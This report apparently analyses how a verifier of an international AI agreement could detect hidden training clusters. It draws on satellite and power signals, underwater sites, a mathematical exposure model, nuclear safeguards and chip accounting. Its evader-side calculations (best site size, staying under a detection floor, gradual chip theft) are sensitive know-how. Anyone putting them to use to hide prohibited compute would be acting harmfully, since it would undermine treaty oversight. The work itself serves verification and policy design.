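Electricity records can also help identify a training cluster, because its consumption is high and nearly constant, whereas most buildings use less power at night. A utility would notice a constant 10 MW load, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants have similar loads. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. At 1 MW, similar customers include large hospitals, cold-storage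 warehouses and telephone exchanges. At 100 kW, there are millions of similar customers in the United States alone.

Pilz and Heim probably undercount similar data centres, because companies that run their own rarely publish figures and information on China is sparse. Their survey also dates from 2023, and the industry has grown since. According to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025), the number of large data centres run by the biggest cloud companies doubled in the five years to the end of 2024. Pilz and Heim put the world total at 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 MW, while other public counts imply totals from about 5,000 to more than 21,000.

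An agreement would make the search easier by requiring lawful owners to declare their AI clusters, which the verifier could then remove from its list of suspected sites. The hospitals, cold stores and smelters would still be on the list.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that satellite images and electricity records are independent, so combining them narrows the search more than either does alone. Combining them does help catch some evasions, because a site that looks ordinary may still use an odd amount of power. It helps less with ruling out false alarms, because a hospital or a cryptocurrency mine needs constant power and a lot of cooling, and so is likely to show up in both.

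Infrared images have a similar problem, because nearly all the electricity a building uses ends up as heat, so buildings that use similar amounts of power should give off similar amounts. Even so, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls infrared images particularly promising because the heat from AI chips is hard to mask. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has 3.5-metre pixels, which should be sharp enough to show the heat of individual buildings. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images, including infrared, to work best alongside inspections of suspect sites.

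Smaller sites also leave fewer paper records. In the United States, data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives their number and capacity. Many other countries do not publish such documents. Baker and colleagues suggest asking suppliers instead, since a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. A 100 MW campus can cost up to a billion dollars before any computers are installed, so it involves many suppliers. A container needs few suppliers, and its small staff means fewer potential whistleblowers.

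Internet monitoring and seismic or acoustic sensors are mainly useful for confirming a suspicion. The heavy traffic of a training run stays on the network inside the site, so monitoring from outside gives at best a weak clue. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling equipment, even underground, but someone has to place them near the suspected site.

### Hidden sites

All this assumes that nobody has tried to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if someone has, a verifier can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They describe concealment as under-investigated and highly uncertain, so their conclusion is a judgement rather than a measured result.

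A site that generates its own electricity won't appear in a utility's records, but its power plant may be visible from the air. In April 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had permits for only 15.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), the most detailed study of a hidden type of site, examines whether a government could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules on the seabed. This would take 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 capsules, each more powerful than any underwater capsule that outsiders have verified. The study found the power supply and cooling manageable.

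Maintenance is the main obstacle. In Microsoft's Project Natick, 864 servers spent two years on the seabed off Orkney, and fewer than 1 per cent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But nobody could repair the failed servers until a ship raised the capsule. Large training runs depend on frequent repairs, many of them to the connections between chips, and sealing the servers in a less corrosive atmosphere doesn't make the optical connections more reliable. At the failure rate Meta recorded for Llama 3.1, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour. Teague and colleagues think a government could compensate with many spare chips and connections, at great cost and with serious delays.

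Once the capsules were running, a verifier would struggle to find them. Seawater disperses the heat, so infrared satellites could probably detect it only in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, but only within about 5 to 20 kilometres. They would usually have to be inside the country's territorial waters, which an agreement would have to permit. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so the verifier would then need sonar to identify the source.

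Construction is easier to detect. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site would need. A verifier could track those ships and the few shipyards able to build the capsules. Tracking them would not reveal a site finished before monitoring began, although repair visits might.

Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites less likely than sites on land. Technicians can reach an underground site far more easily than an underwater one. An ordinary industrial building is the easiest to use, because equipment arrives in ordinary deliveries, staff attract no attention and there is little construction to see. Teague and colleagues add that sites on land may be easier to find once they are running. For a verifier, plain warehouses deserve more attention than underwater sites.

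The public studies don't show what intelligence agencies can do, because they rely on commercial images and open records, while agencies also have better satellites, intercepted communications and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open research can. The public results are therefore a fair minimum for what agencies can detect when nobody has tried to hide the site. No public tests exist that could set a minimum for hidden sites.

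### What stretching does to each signal

If an evader does a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, the run takes 292 days instead of 29, and the signals available to a verifier change in three different ways.

| What the signal depends on | Examples | Effect of using a tenth of the chips for ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the site | Cooling plant, heat, floor area, grid load, number of staff | Weaker |
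| Time | Satellite passes, meter readings, random inspections, months in which somebody might talk | Stronger |
| Total size of the run | Energy used, electricity bill, number of hardware failures | Unchanged |

Signals that depend on a site's size weaken unevenly as the site gets smaller. A site of 30,000 chips needs much the same kinds of equipment as one of 100,000, so cutting a run from 100,000 chips to 30,000 makes it only slightly harder to detect. Cutting from 10,000 chips to 1,000 helps the evader much more, because the smaller site's cooling plant is like those at many hospitals, while the larger site's looks out of place. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, that cut makes training take about nine months longer.

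A longer run gives the verifier more chances to detect it, but these help only if each one can reveal something new. The hundredth photograph of a container with two air conditioners is no more informative than the first. A disgruntled employee or a random inspection could expose the same container on any day, so those risks increase with the length of the run.

Stretching or splitting a run does not change its total energy use, but that total is small. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about 7 GWh, as much as a single large building with a constant load of 0.8 MW uses in a year. Wasil and colleagues note that a verifier can estimate the FLOP a data centre has done by measuring the energy it receives, but that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Energy is therefore more useful for estimating the size of a run at a suspected site than for finding the site.

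Spending and missing chips also show up in records, and stretching a run can reduce both. At $50,000 per chip, 10,000 chips cost $500 million and 1,000 cost $50 million, so an evader who obtains only the chips needed for a slower run spends less and leaves fewer chips unaccounted for. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments look for missing chips in customs data, for example when a region imports far more AI chips than its declared sites need, and check bank reports of unusual purchases. If the evader already has 10,000 hidden chips, running only 1,000 of them does not reduce the number missing.

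This is one reason why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". Tracking can show that chips are missing whether they are in a 100 MW hall or a container, and whether the run lasts a month or two years. Splitting a run usually increases the number of missing chips, even though each of the 34 sites in Rahman's network for 10²⁵ FLOP would draw at most about 16 kW.

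## When a longer or more scattered run is more likely to be caught

An evader who uses a tenth of the chips for ten times as long weakens some of the verifier's signals but gives others more time to work. Rahman describes the same tradeoff for split runs. Whistleblower rewards and intelligence work are more effective against a long operation, but a fast one needs more hardware, so it costs more, has more sites and is more visible. He expects that some evaders, including those training the most capable models, would choose long runs, up to the limits that Sevilla and colleagues calculated. This is a judgement, as he gives no formula for weighing the two effects.

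Whether he is right depends on how quickly a site becomes harder to find as it shrinks. The model below makes that condition exact. It is an illustration made for this report, not taken from Rahman's paper, and it is not based on data about hidden AI sites.

### The exposure model

The detection rate is the chance per day that the verifier finds an operation that is still hidden. Suppose that for a site of N chips it is

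a × N^b

Here a sets the overall level of the detection rate, and b sets how strongly the rate depends on the number of chips at a site. If b is 0, small sites are as easy to find as large ones. If b is 1, a site with a tenth of the chips has a tenth of the detection rate. That smaller site would have about a third of the larger site's rate if b were 0.5, and about a thirtieth if b were 1.5.

A run of C FLOP on chips that each deliver k FLOP a day lasts C/(kN) days. Its exposure is the detection rate added up over all those days:

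exposure = a × N^b × C/(kN) = (aC/k) × N^(b−1)

On each day, the operation stays hidden with a probability of one minus the detection rate. Multiplying these probabilities over the whole run gives e^(−exposure) when the daily rate is small, so

chance of detection before the run ends = 1 − e^(−exposure)

An evader who stretches a run reduces N, which lowers the exposure only if b is above 1. Stretching a run tenfold therefore helps the evader only if the smaller site is less than a tenth as likely to be found on any given day.

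Suppose the verifier has a 50 per cent chance of finding the 10²⁵ FLOP run during the 29 days that 10,000 H100-equivalents take to complete it. The exposure is then 0.69, because e^(−0.69) is 0.5. The table shows what happens if the evader uses 1,000 chips for 292 days instead.

| b | Detection rate of the smaller site | Exposure over 292 days | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 6.9 | 99.9% |
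| 0.5 | About a third | 2.2 | 89% |
| 1 | A tenth | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1.5 | About a thirtieth | 0.22 | 20% |
| 2 | A hundredth | 0.07 | 7% |

The same decision can nearly double the evader's risk or cut it by more than half, depending on a number that nobody has measured.

These figures count any discovery before the run ends, even one on the last day. If the verifier needs 20 days to confirm a violation and respond, it must discover the short run within the first 9 days, or the long run within the first 272, to act in time. Stretching then helps the evader only if b is above about 1.5.

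### Why splitting obeys the same condition

If the evader divides the N chips among n equal sites, each has N/n chips. Their detection rates add up to

n × a × (N/n)^b = a × N^b × n^(1−b)

The run takes as long as before, so the exposure changes by a factor of n^(1−b). Stretching the run n times changes it by exactly the same factor. The total chip-time is the same in both cases, so the exposure depends only on the size of each site:

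exposure = (C/k) × (detection rate of one site ÷ chips at that site)

Ten sites of 1,000 chips running for 29 days have the same exposure as one site of 1,000 chips running for 292 days.

The two are no longer equal once splitting wastes computation. Rahman's cheapest network for 10²⁵ FLOP has 34 sites of 16 chips, but a single site could do the run in the same two years with about 200. The 34 sites have a lower combined detection rate only if 34 × 16^b is less than 200^b, so b must be above 1.4. For 10²⁶ FLOP, 4,706 sites of 16 chips have a lower combined rate than one site of 2,000 only if b is above 1.75.

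An evader might still split the run when b is lower than this, because each small site is legal on its own and easier to explain to an inspector. But the detection rate alone would give less reason to split a run than to stretch it.

### Leaks that do not depend on size

Some risks of detection barely change with the number of chips. Scher and colleagues expect that people working on a secret run may report it because they fear what it could produce. That fear depends on the project's purpose, so it could arise as easily in a team running 100 chips as in one running 10,000. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments could pay whistleblowers, but note that other countries may see this as paying their citizens to betray them.

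Adding a constant rate c for such leaks gives a detection rate of a × N^b + c, and the exposure becomes

exposure = (C/k) × (a × N^(b−1) + c/N)

If b is 1 or less, a larger site always reduces the exposure, because the leak term shrinks and the other term does not grow. The evader should then put every available chip in one place and finish as fast as possible. If b is above 1, the size term grows with N while the leak term shrinks. The exposure is lowest where its slope is zero:

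a × (b−1) × N^(b−2) − c/N² = 0

N^b = c / (a × (b−1))

At this size, making the site 1 per cent larger raises its total detection rate by 1 per cent and shortens the run by 1 per cent, so a small change in size doesn't help the evader. The evader is more likely to be caught with a much larger site, which is easier to detect, or a much smaller one, where the run takes longer.

The next table continues the example, assuming b = 1.5 and a 10 per cent chance each year that somebody leaks.

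| Chips | Duration | Exposure from size | Exposure from leaks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 years | 0.07 | 0.84 | 60% |
| 400 | 2 years | 0.14 | 0.21 | 29% |
| 840 (best) | 348 days | 0.20 | 0.10 | 26% |
| 3,000 | 97 days | 0.38 | 0.03 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 0.69 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 2.19 | Almost none | 89% |

Using anywhere from 400 to 3,000 chips raises the evader's chance of detection by at most seven percentage points over the best size, so a verifier can't use the formula to predict the exact size of a hidden site.

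The formula for the best site size does not include the size of the run, C, so an evader planning 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁵ would still want sites of about 840 chips. The evader would run one site for ten times as long or, ignoring the losses from splitting, build ten sites. Either way, the exposure is ten times higher, and the chance of detection rises from 26 to 95 per cent.

A verifier can raise the evader's risk by encouraging leaks, which favours a larger site, or by improving the methods that depend on size, which favours a smaller one. If leaks become twice as frequent, the evader's best site grows to about 1,300 chips and the chance of detection there rises to 32 per cent. If the size-dependent rate doubles instead, the best site shrinks to about 530 chips and the chance rises to 38 per cent. Doubling the size-dependent rate raises the risk more here only because b is 1.5. The two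 changes would have the same effect if b were 2, and doubling the leaks would have the larger effect if b were above 2.

Leaks also affect the choice between stretching and splitting. If every site has its own crew and each crew may talk, ten sites running for 29 days are as likely to have a leak as one site running for 292 days. But if only a few managers know what the machines are for, splitting the run lowers the risk because those managers have to keep the secret for less time. In the example, ten sites of 1,000 chips would then have a 20 per cent chance of detection, compared with 26 per cent for a single site running ten times as long, before counting the losses from splitting.

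### A sharp visibility floor

The power law assumes that a site becomes gradually harder to find as it shrinks. The satellite evidence suggests something more abrupt, since the one available test found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Suppose the verifier quickly finds any site above some floor, and below it can rely only on leaks. The exposure below the floor is then

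exposure = (C/k) × c/N

The chance of detection falls as the number of chips, N, rises, so the evader's best site is the largest one that stays below the floor. With a floor at 10,000 chips and the same 10 per cent yearly chance of a leak, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP just below the floor has a 0.8 per cent chance of detection. Stretching the run out by using only 1,000 chips would raise the chance to 8 per cent, and using 100 chips would raise it to 57 per cent.

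Lowering the detection floor helps the verifier even if it reveals no sites directly. If better imagery lowered the floor from 10,000 chips to 1,000, an evader staying just below it would need 292 days instead of 29 to finish the same run, with ten times the risk of a leak.

If other signals still depend on size below the floor, the evader's best size is the smaller of the floor and the best size from the earlier formula. In the example with b = 1.5, the formula gave 840 chips, so a floor at 10,000 would not change the best size.

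The evader doesn't know exactly where the floor is either, because Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence does not establish the smallest site analysts could find. An evader who thinks the floor might be as low as 3 MW would use no more than 3,000 chips and need 97 days instead of 29. A verifier may therefore benefit from keeping its best detection results secret. Publishing them could deter some evaders, but others would learn how large a site they can safely build.

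### When repeated looks fail for the same reason

Adding up detection rates assumes that each day gives the verifier an independent chance of finding the site. This is often wrong for satellite images. Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy* (2019) reported that commercial satellites could already pass over the same place several times a day. One company, BlackSky, claimed 40 to 70 passes a day over major cities. At 40 passes a day, a 29-day run would have 1,160 passes. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the site, the verifier would find it 69 per cent of the time, and almost always if the run lasted 292 days. These rates would not apply to photographs of a warehouse with ordinary air conditioning, because every photograph fails to reveal the chips for the same reason.

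A more realistic version divides sites into those that a method can eventually expose and a share q that it never will:

chance of detection = (1 − q) × (1 − e^(−exposure))

Suppose q is 40 per cent and the verifier still has a 50 per cent chance of finding the 29-day run. Stretching the run tenfold with b = 0.5 raises that chance only to 60 per cent, the most it can reach however long the run lasts. In the original model, it rose to 89 per cent.

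The most serious objection to relying on time to expose a run is that the share of undetectable sites probably also grows as sites get smaller. If that share were 40 per cent at 10,000 chips and 90 per cent at 1,000, the chance of finding the smaller site could never exceed 10 per cent, however long the run lasted and whatever b was. Stretching would then help the evader even if b were well below 1 for the sites the verifier can find.

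It also changes what a long period without discoveries means. Suppose 40 per cent of sites are undetectable, and each month the verifier finds half of the detectable sites that remain. After six months, 98 per cent of the sites still hidden are undetectable. Repeating the same search would achieve almost nothing, so the verifier would do better to try a different method. Even continuous measurement can fail in this way, as the power-meter test in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* did for some runs under the strongest disguise.

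Random inspections avoid this problem because each one gives the verifier a new chance of picking the right building, but that chance is small. Rahman cites as a precedent the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear sites from 2011 to 2022. At that rate, inspectors choosing among 10,000 similar buildings would have a 0.18 per cent chance of visiting any given building each year. They would need other evidence to shorten the list before a longer run gave them a good chance of catching it.

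Using independent detection methods helps more than repeating the same one. If a satellite search would miss a site 60 per cent of the time and an unrelated search of purchase records would miss it 70 per cent of the time, both would miss it 42 per cent of the time. The gain is smaller if both fail for the same reason, as they might when an evader uses an existing factory with a large electricity contract and a history of buying industrial equipment.

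### Sites that share people and purchases

Splitting a run creates a similar problem between sites. Suppose each of 34 sites has a 2 per cent chance of detection during the run. If the detections are independent, the verifier has about a 50 per cent chance of finding at least one site. If one crew operates all the sites and the verifier can find them only through that crew, it has a 2 per cent chance of finding all 34 and otherwise finds none. The average number of sites it finds is 0.68 in both cases.

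A verifier is more likely to find at least one site when the sites are independent, but that find may not lead to the others. Sharing a crew makes a first find much less likely, but a single find could then expose the whole network at once. An evader has to choose between these risks, and the exposure model covers only the chance of a first find.

Buying chips also risks detection, and that risk depends on how many chips the evader obtains rather than how long they run. Suppose obtaining 10,000 chips carries a 50 per cent chance of detection, in addition to the 50 per cent chance during the 29-day run. The total exposure is then 1.39, which is a 75 per cent chance of detection. Buying only 1,000 chips cuts the purchase exposure from 0.69 to 0.07. Stretching the run then reduces the total risk if b is above about 0.7, whereas without the purchase risk b had to be above 1.

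Effective chip tracking therefore gives an evader who still has to acquire chips a reason to use fewer of them for longer, even where a longer run is more likely to be detected at the site. This reason does not apply to an evader who already holds 10,000 hidden chips.

Splitting adds to the purchase risk instead, because the network needs more chips for the same result.

### Detection rates that change during a run

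The detection rate may rise during a run, because analysts develop better methods and can re-examine old images or purchase records once they learn from a new discovery what to look for. The owner of a hidden site then has to evade later searches as well as the one they planned for.

If the detection rate starts at h and grows exponentially at rate r, the exposure over a run of length T is

h × (e^(rT) − 1) / r

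If the verifier's detection rate doubled every year, exposure would rise by 3 per cent for a 29-day run, 34 per cent for a 292-day run and 116 per cent for a two-year run. In the tenfold example, stretching would then help the evader only if b exceeded 1.11, instead of 1.

The rate can also fall, because operators may learn to avoid mistakes, deliveries stop once the site is complete, and neighbours get used to the site. The verifier's rate could fall too if governments lose interest in the agreement or cut the inspection budget. Re-examining old records may also identify a run only after it ends. That can still help to punish the evader and deter others, but the model will already exist.

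Many risks of detection are also highest before training starts, when the evader buys chips, installs power and recruits staff. Stretching a run does not repeat that stage, so the first month of a long run may carry far more risk than the tenth. To the extent this is true, the model overstates how much a long run adds to the evader's risk.

### The evidence for b

There is no empirical estimate of b for AI. An estimate would require the start and discovery dates of hidden training sites of different sizes, and no public record of these exists. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario for an internationally managed slowdown of AI published in July 2026, includes modelling of covert projects. The group calls this modelling a best guess and says that its members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain.

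Nuclear programmes are the most obvious comparison. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the strongest modern verification systems have had no known major failures. But an older system of IAEA inspections, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In each case, either someone discovered the weapons programme or the state abandoned it before obtaining a weapon.

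Some secret nuclear work lasted for many years. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* dates the clandestine phase of Iran's programme from the late 1980s to the early 2000s. Iran had been building its Fordow enrichment plant for years when the American, French and British leaders revealed it in 2009, according to the American broadcaster KVIA. If a hidden AI site had an even chance of lasting ten years undetected, a verifier would have a 5 per cent chance of finding it during a 292-day run and a 13 per cent chance during a 740-day run.

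These cases don't give a reliable estimate of b. There are few of them, the sites did different kinds of work, and any undetected sites are missing from the list. The comparison may also be too favourable to the verifier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and the research needs relatively few chips.

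Bouchard and Ouellet (2011), in *Is small beautiful?*, studied 112 imprisoned men who had dealt drugs in the three years before their incarceration. They used a statistical model of how long each man avoided arrest and found that the size of his organisation made no difference. Dealers with larger core networks of criminal contacts lasted longer, and cocaine dealers faced more risk than cannabis dealers.

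The result could mean that b is 0 or that b is 1. If a dealer's arrest corresponds to the discovery of a site, the rate does not depend on size, so b is 0 and stretching would be a mistake for the evader. But if every member has the same risk whatever the organisation's size, a group with ten times as many members should have ten times as many arrests. If any one arrest exposes the whole group, b is then 1 and stretching makes no difference.

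Neither reading transfers well to AI. The study sampled only men who had gone to prison, so it left out dealers the police never caught. A hidden training site, unlike a dealer, does not have to meet customers, and its staff does not grow in proportion to its chips. Bouchard and Ouellet start from the established finding that the risks of illegal markets keep drug organisations small. This suggests that dealers believe size is dangerous, even though the study found no such effect.

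Counts of buildings also give a rough estimate of b. If a verifier carried out the same number of random inspections each year among buildings of each size, its chance of reaching a particular site would be inversely proportional to the number of similar buildings. By Pilz and Heim's estimates, there are 8 to 90 times as many data centres above 0.1 MW as above 10 MW. Since the size threshold differs by a factor of 100, this implies that b is between about 0.4 and 1.0, so stretching would not help the evader.

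That calculation assumes that inspectors can tell which buildings are data centres. If they cannot, a site drawing 100 kW is one of millions of commercial buildings with similar consumption. If there are 2,000 candidates at 10 MW and two million at 100 kW, a thousand times as many, then b is 1.5 and stretching the run helps the evader considerably. By this reasoning, b depends on how well a verifier can separate data centres from hospitals, cold stores and offices. Declarations, supplier records and informants that shorten the list of small candidates would lower b and make a long run riskier for the evader.

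Uncertainty about b alone does not favour either side. An evader who thinks b is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 would expect a 54 per cent chance of detection if it stretched the 10,000-chip run tenfold, and 50 per cent if it did not. Whether it stretched the run would probably depend on other considerations, such as how many chips it can obtain.

Governments could measure part of b by installing equipment that draws 1 MW in some ordinary buildings and 10 MW in others, asking analysts who do not know the locations to search for it, and recording how long each search takes. If the search times fit the model, ten finds at each size would give b to within about 0.4, which might not be enough to show whether b is above 1. Forty finds at each size would give it to within about 0.2. The trial would test satellite images and electricity records better than informants, because the people installing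 the decoys would have no crime to report. It would also have to count the sites that the analysts never found, since leaving them out would make small sites look easier to find than they are.

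## The detection lag a verifier should plan for

The exposure model also gives the detection lag. If a verifier's daily chance of finding a site of N chips is a × N^b, it would find half of all such sites within

median time to find = ln 2 / (a × N^b)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. The full lag is this time plus the time the verifier needs to confirm the violation. An evader who stretches a run by a factor s uses N/s chips, so the median time to find the site grows by a factor of s^b, while the run grows by a factor of s. For any b above 0, a slower run takes longer to find. The verifier's chance of finding it before it ends falls only if b is above 1, because only then does the time to find grow faster than the run.

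In the example, a 10²⁵ FLOP run takes 29 days on 10,000 H100-equivalents. The verifier has an even chance of finding the chips in that time, so its median detection time is 29 days. The table shows what happens if the evader instead uses 1,000 chips for 292 days.

| b | Median time to find the smaller site | Compared with the 292-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 days | A tenth |
| 0.5 | 92 days | Just under a third |
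| 1 | 292 days | Equal |
| 1.5 | 917 days | Three times as long |
| 2 | 8 years | Ten times as long |

If b is 0.5, the median time to find the site more than triples, but the verifier gets more warning. Half the time, it finds the site with at least 200 days of the run left.

The median is a lenient standard, since half of all sites take longer. In this model, finding 90 per cent of sites takes 3.3 times as long as finding half. A verifier that wants a 90 per cent chance of acting in time therefore needs

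median time to find < 0.3 × (run duration − confirmation time − response time)

If confirmation and response together take 20 days, the median detection lag has to be below 3 days for a 29-day run, 82 days for a 292-day run and 217 days for a run at the 740-day treaty limit.

### The run most likely to finish unseen

When small sites are harder to find, a system quick enough to catch a 29-day run may be too slow to catch a 292-day run, so a verifier should not plan only for the fastest possible run. In the example with b = 1.5 and a 10 per cent yearly chance of a leak, the evader's best choice was 840 chips for 348 days, with a 26 per cent chance of detection. The median time to find that site is about 800 days, compared with 29 days for the 10,000-chip site. A verifier that advertised the 29-day figure would be reporting its detection time for a run that a careful evader would avoid.

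The safer method is to calculate the chance of detection for every site size the evader could use and plan for the lowest. In this example, the verifier would have to multiply all its detection rates by 2.3 to have an even chance of detecting the 840-chip run, and by 7.6 to have a 90 per cent chance. If detection instead has a sharp size floor, the worst case is a fast run at the largest site below it. With only leaks to rely on, the verifier would take a median of 6.6 years to find a site that needs 29 days to finish its run.

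A verifier that needs 20 days to confirm and respond cannot stop a 10²⁵ FLOP run on more than about 14,600 chips, because the run takes less than 20 days. In the example with b = 1.5, an evader with fewer than about 8,000 hidden chips still does best using roughly 1,000 of them, and the verifier has a 25 per cent chance of finding that site early enough to act. An evader with more than 8,000 does better using them all and finishing before anyone can respond. So the lag to plan for depends partly on how many chips the evader could have hidden, which searching for buildings does not reveal.

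### Half-finished runs

Detecting a run before it ends can still be too late, because an evader whose run stops halfway keeps the last saved weights, which are a working model. Half of a 10²⁵ FLOP run is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the MIRI draft's ban threshold. The model would probably be slightly worse than one sized for that amount of training. Even so, if software improves threefold a year, losing half the computation sets the evader back only about seven and a half months.

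The point when a run crosses the legal limit is a stricter deadline. The 29-day run crosses the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on its third day. A verifier with a 50 per cent chance of finding the site during the whole run has a 29 per cent chance of finding it by the halfway point and a 7 per cent chance of finding it before the run crosses the limit.

Stopping the chips also does not recover weights that the evader has already copied. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies arms control lessons to AI and points out that a system that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

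### How nuclear inspectors handle slow theft

The IAEA has to catch both quick and slow diversions of nuclear material. Its unit of measure is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Under its timeliness goals, inspectors should be able to detect that such an amount is missing within one month if it is plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready for use, three months if that material is in spent reactor fuel, and one year if it is low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment.

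A state can divert a significant quantity of material abruptly, in a short time, or in a protracted way, through small removals typically spread over a year. Cameras and seals work well against abrupt diversion because the state has to move a lot of material at once. They are weaker against protracted diversion because each removal can be small enough to resemble routine work.

Inspectors catch the slow version mainly by accounting. At intervals they compare

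missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Spreading the removals over many months makes each one harder to see but does not reduce the total, which appears at the next full count. The weak point of this accounting is measurement error. A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting is far more precise when the material comes in separate items that inspectors can count, such as sealed fuel assemblies.

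Like fuel assemblies, chips are whole items with serial numbers, so nobody can remove 1 per cent of each one. The same formula works for a national stock of chips, counting production and imports as receipts, and exports and destroyed chips as shipments.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Eight kilograms of plutonium is dangerous however long a state holds it, but the danger from chips depends on how long they run. A hundred chips can reach 10²⁴ FLOP if they run for 292 days. An agreement on chips therefore has to limit the number of missing chips multiplied by the time they are missing.

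A significant quantity of nuclear material also stays the same from year to year, but governments may have to lower a compute limit as algorithms improve. If they cut the limit tenfold, the number of chips they could safely lose would fall tenfold.

An evader can use chips for a prohibited run without moving them from their declared sites. Inspectors who only counted chips would miss this, so they also need power meters or other monitoring at those sites. Inspectors can recover stolen plutonium, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a model.

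The largest difference between nuclear and AI verification is the starting point. Nuclear inspectors begin with a state's declaration of its material and verify it, and even so the IAEA's older system missed undeclared programmes. Most AI chips went to private buyers before any agreement existed, and no government holds a complete list, so a verifier could count the declared chips accurately and still miss undeclared ones.

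### Time to threshold

For chips, the equivalent of the IAEA's conversion time is the time to threshold:

time to threshold = prohibited total / (unaccounted chips × FLOP per chip per day)

At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 1,000 unaccounted chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days and 10²⁵ in 292.

Now suppose a verifier counts the whole stock at regular intervals. In the worst case, the chips go missing just after a count, and the verifier learns of it only at the next one. It then has to trace the discrepancy, confirm a violation and respond. To act in time, it needs

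interval between counts < time to threshold − (confirmation time + response time)

The table assumes 30 days for confirmation and response.

| Unaccounted chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Longest safe interval | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Longest safe interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 292 days | 262 days | 8 years | Nearly 8 years |
| 300 | 97 days | 67 days | 2.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | None | 292 days | 262 days |
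| 3,000 | 10 days | None | 97 days | 67 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | None | 29 days | None |

"None" means that even continuous counting would be too slow, because the chips would reach the limit before the verifier could respond. An evader using 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation would be 2.5 times faster. A thousand chips would then reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 117 days, and the longest safe interval between counts would be 87 days. A quarterly count would be slightly too slow, but a monthly one would leave some margin.

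The formula also gives the number of chips a verifier can tolerate losing for a given lag. A verifier that can count chips only once a quarter, and needs 30 days after each count, has a lag of about 121 days. At the slower training rate, it can tolerate losing about 2,400 chips under a 10²⁵ limit but only 240 under the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ limit. At the faster rate, the figures are about 970 and 97.

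### Counting a very large stock

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. To notice the loss of 1,000, a verifier would need records accurate to about one chip in 20,000. An error of 0.1 per cent would be about 20,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in two weeks if each were equal to an H100.

Sampling makes the count manageable. If 1,000 of the 20.2 million chips are missing, inspectors who pick about 60,000 at random from the records and look for them have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But if clerical errors affect one record in a thousand, the same sample also contains about 60 wrong records, alongside perhaps three that conceal a theft. The inspectors then have to trace all 63, and the time this takes is part of the detection lag.

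Gradual losses create the same problem as protracted diversion. Suppose an evader takes d chips a day and puts each one to work immediately. After t days, the accumulated chip-time is

d × t² / 2

Setting this equal to the chip-time of the prohibited run, W, gives

t = √(2W / d)

An evader who takes ten chips a week reaches 10²⁴ FLOP after about 200 days, by which time 290 chips are missing. Taking all 290 on the first day would halve that time, and the same ratio holds for any steady rate of theft. Slow theft therefore gives the verifier more time to detect it, but the verifier may never notice.

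If the verifier accepts up to 50 unexplained losses a month, a thief who takes about 43 items a month will pass every monthly check. The verifier can detect the thefts by comparing each count with the original stock rather than the previous count. Over a year, the thefts add up to 520, while the tolerance grows to only about 170 because random errors in the records partly cancel out.

False reports of chip failure create another gap. If owners report 1 per cent of a million chips as broken each year, and a tenth of those reports are false, 1,000 working chips a year are no longer counted. Inspectors can close the gap by watching the owner destroy each chip reported as broken.

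### How many chips are already missing

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to their owners. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million are in China, and 3.36 million belong to other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown. They expect further work to trace most of these, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

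The bound is optimistic in one respect, because knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. A known company could keep chips at an undeclared site, and Epoch AI's database of data centres covers less than half of the world's AI compute.

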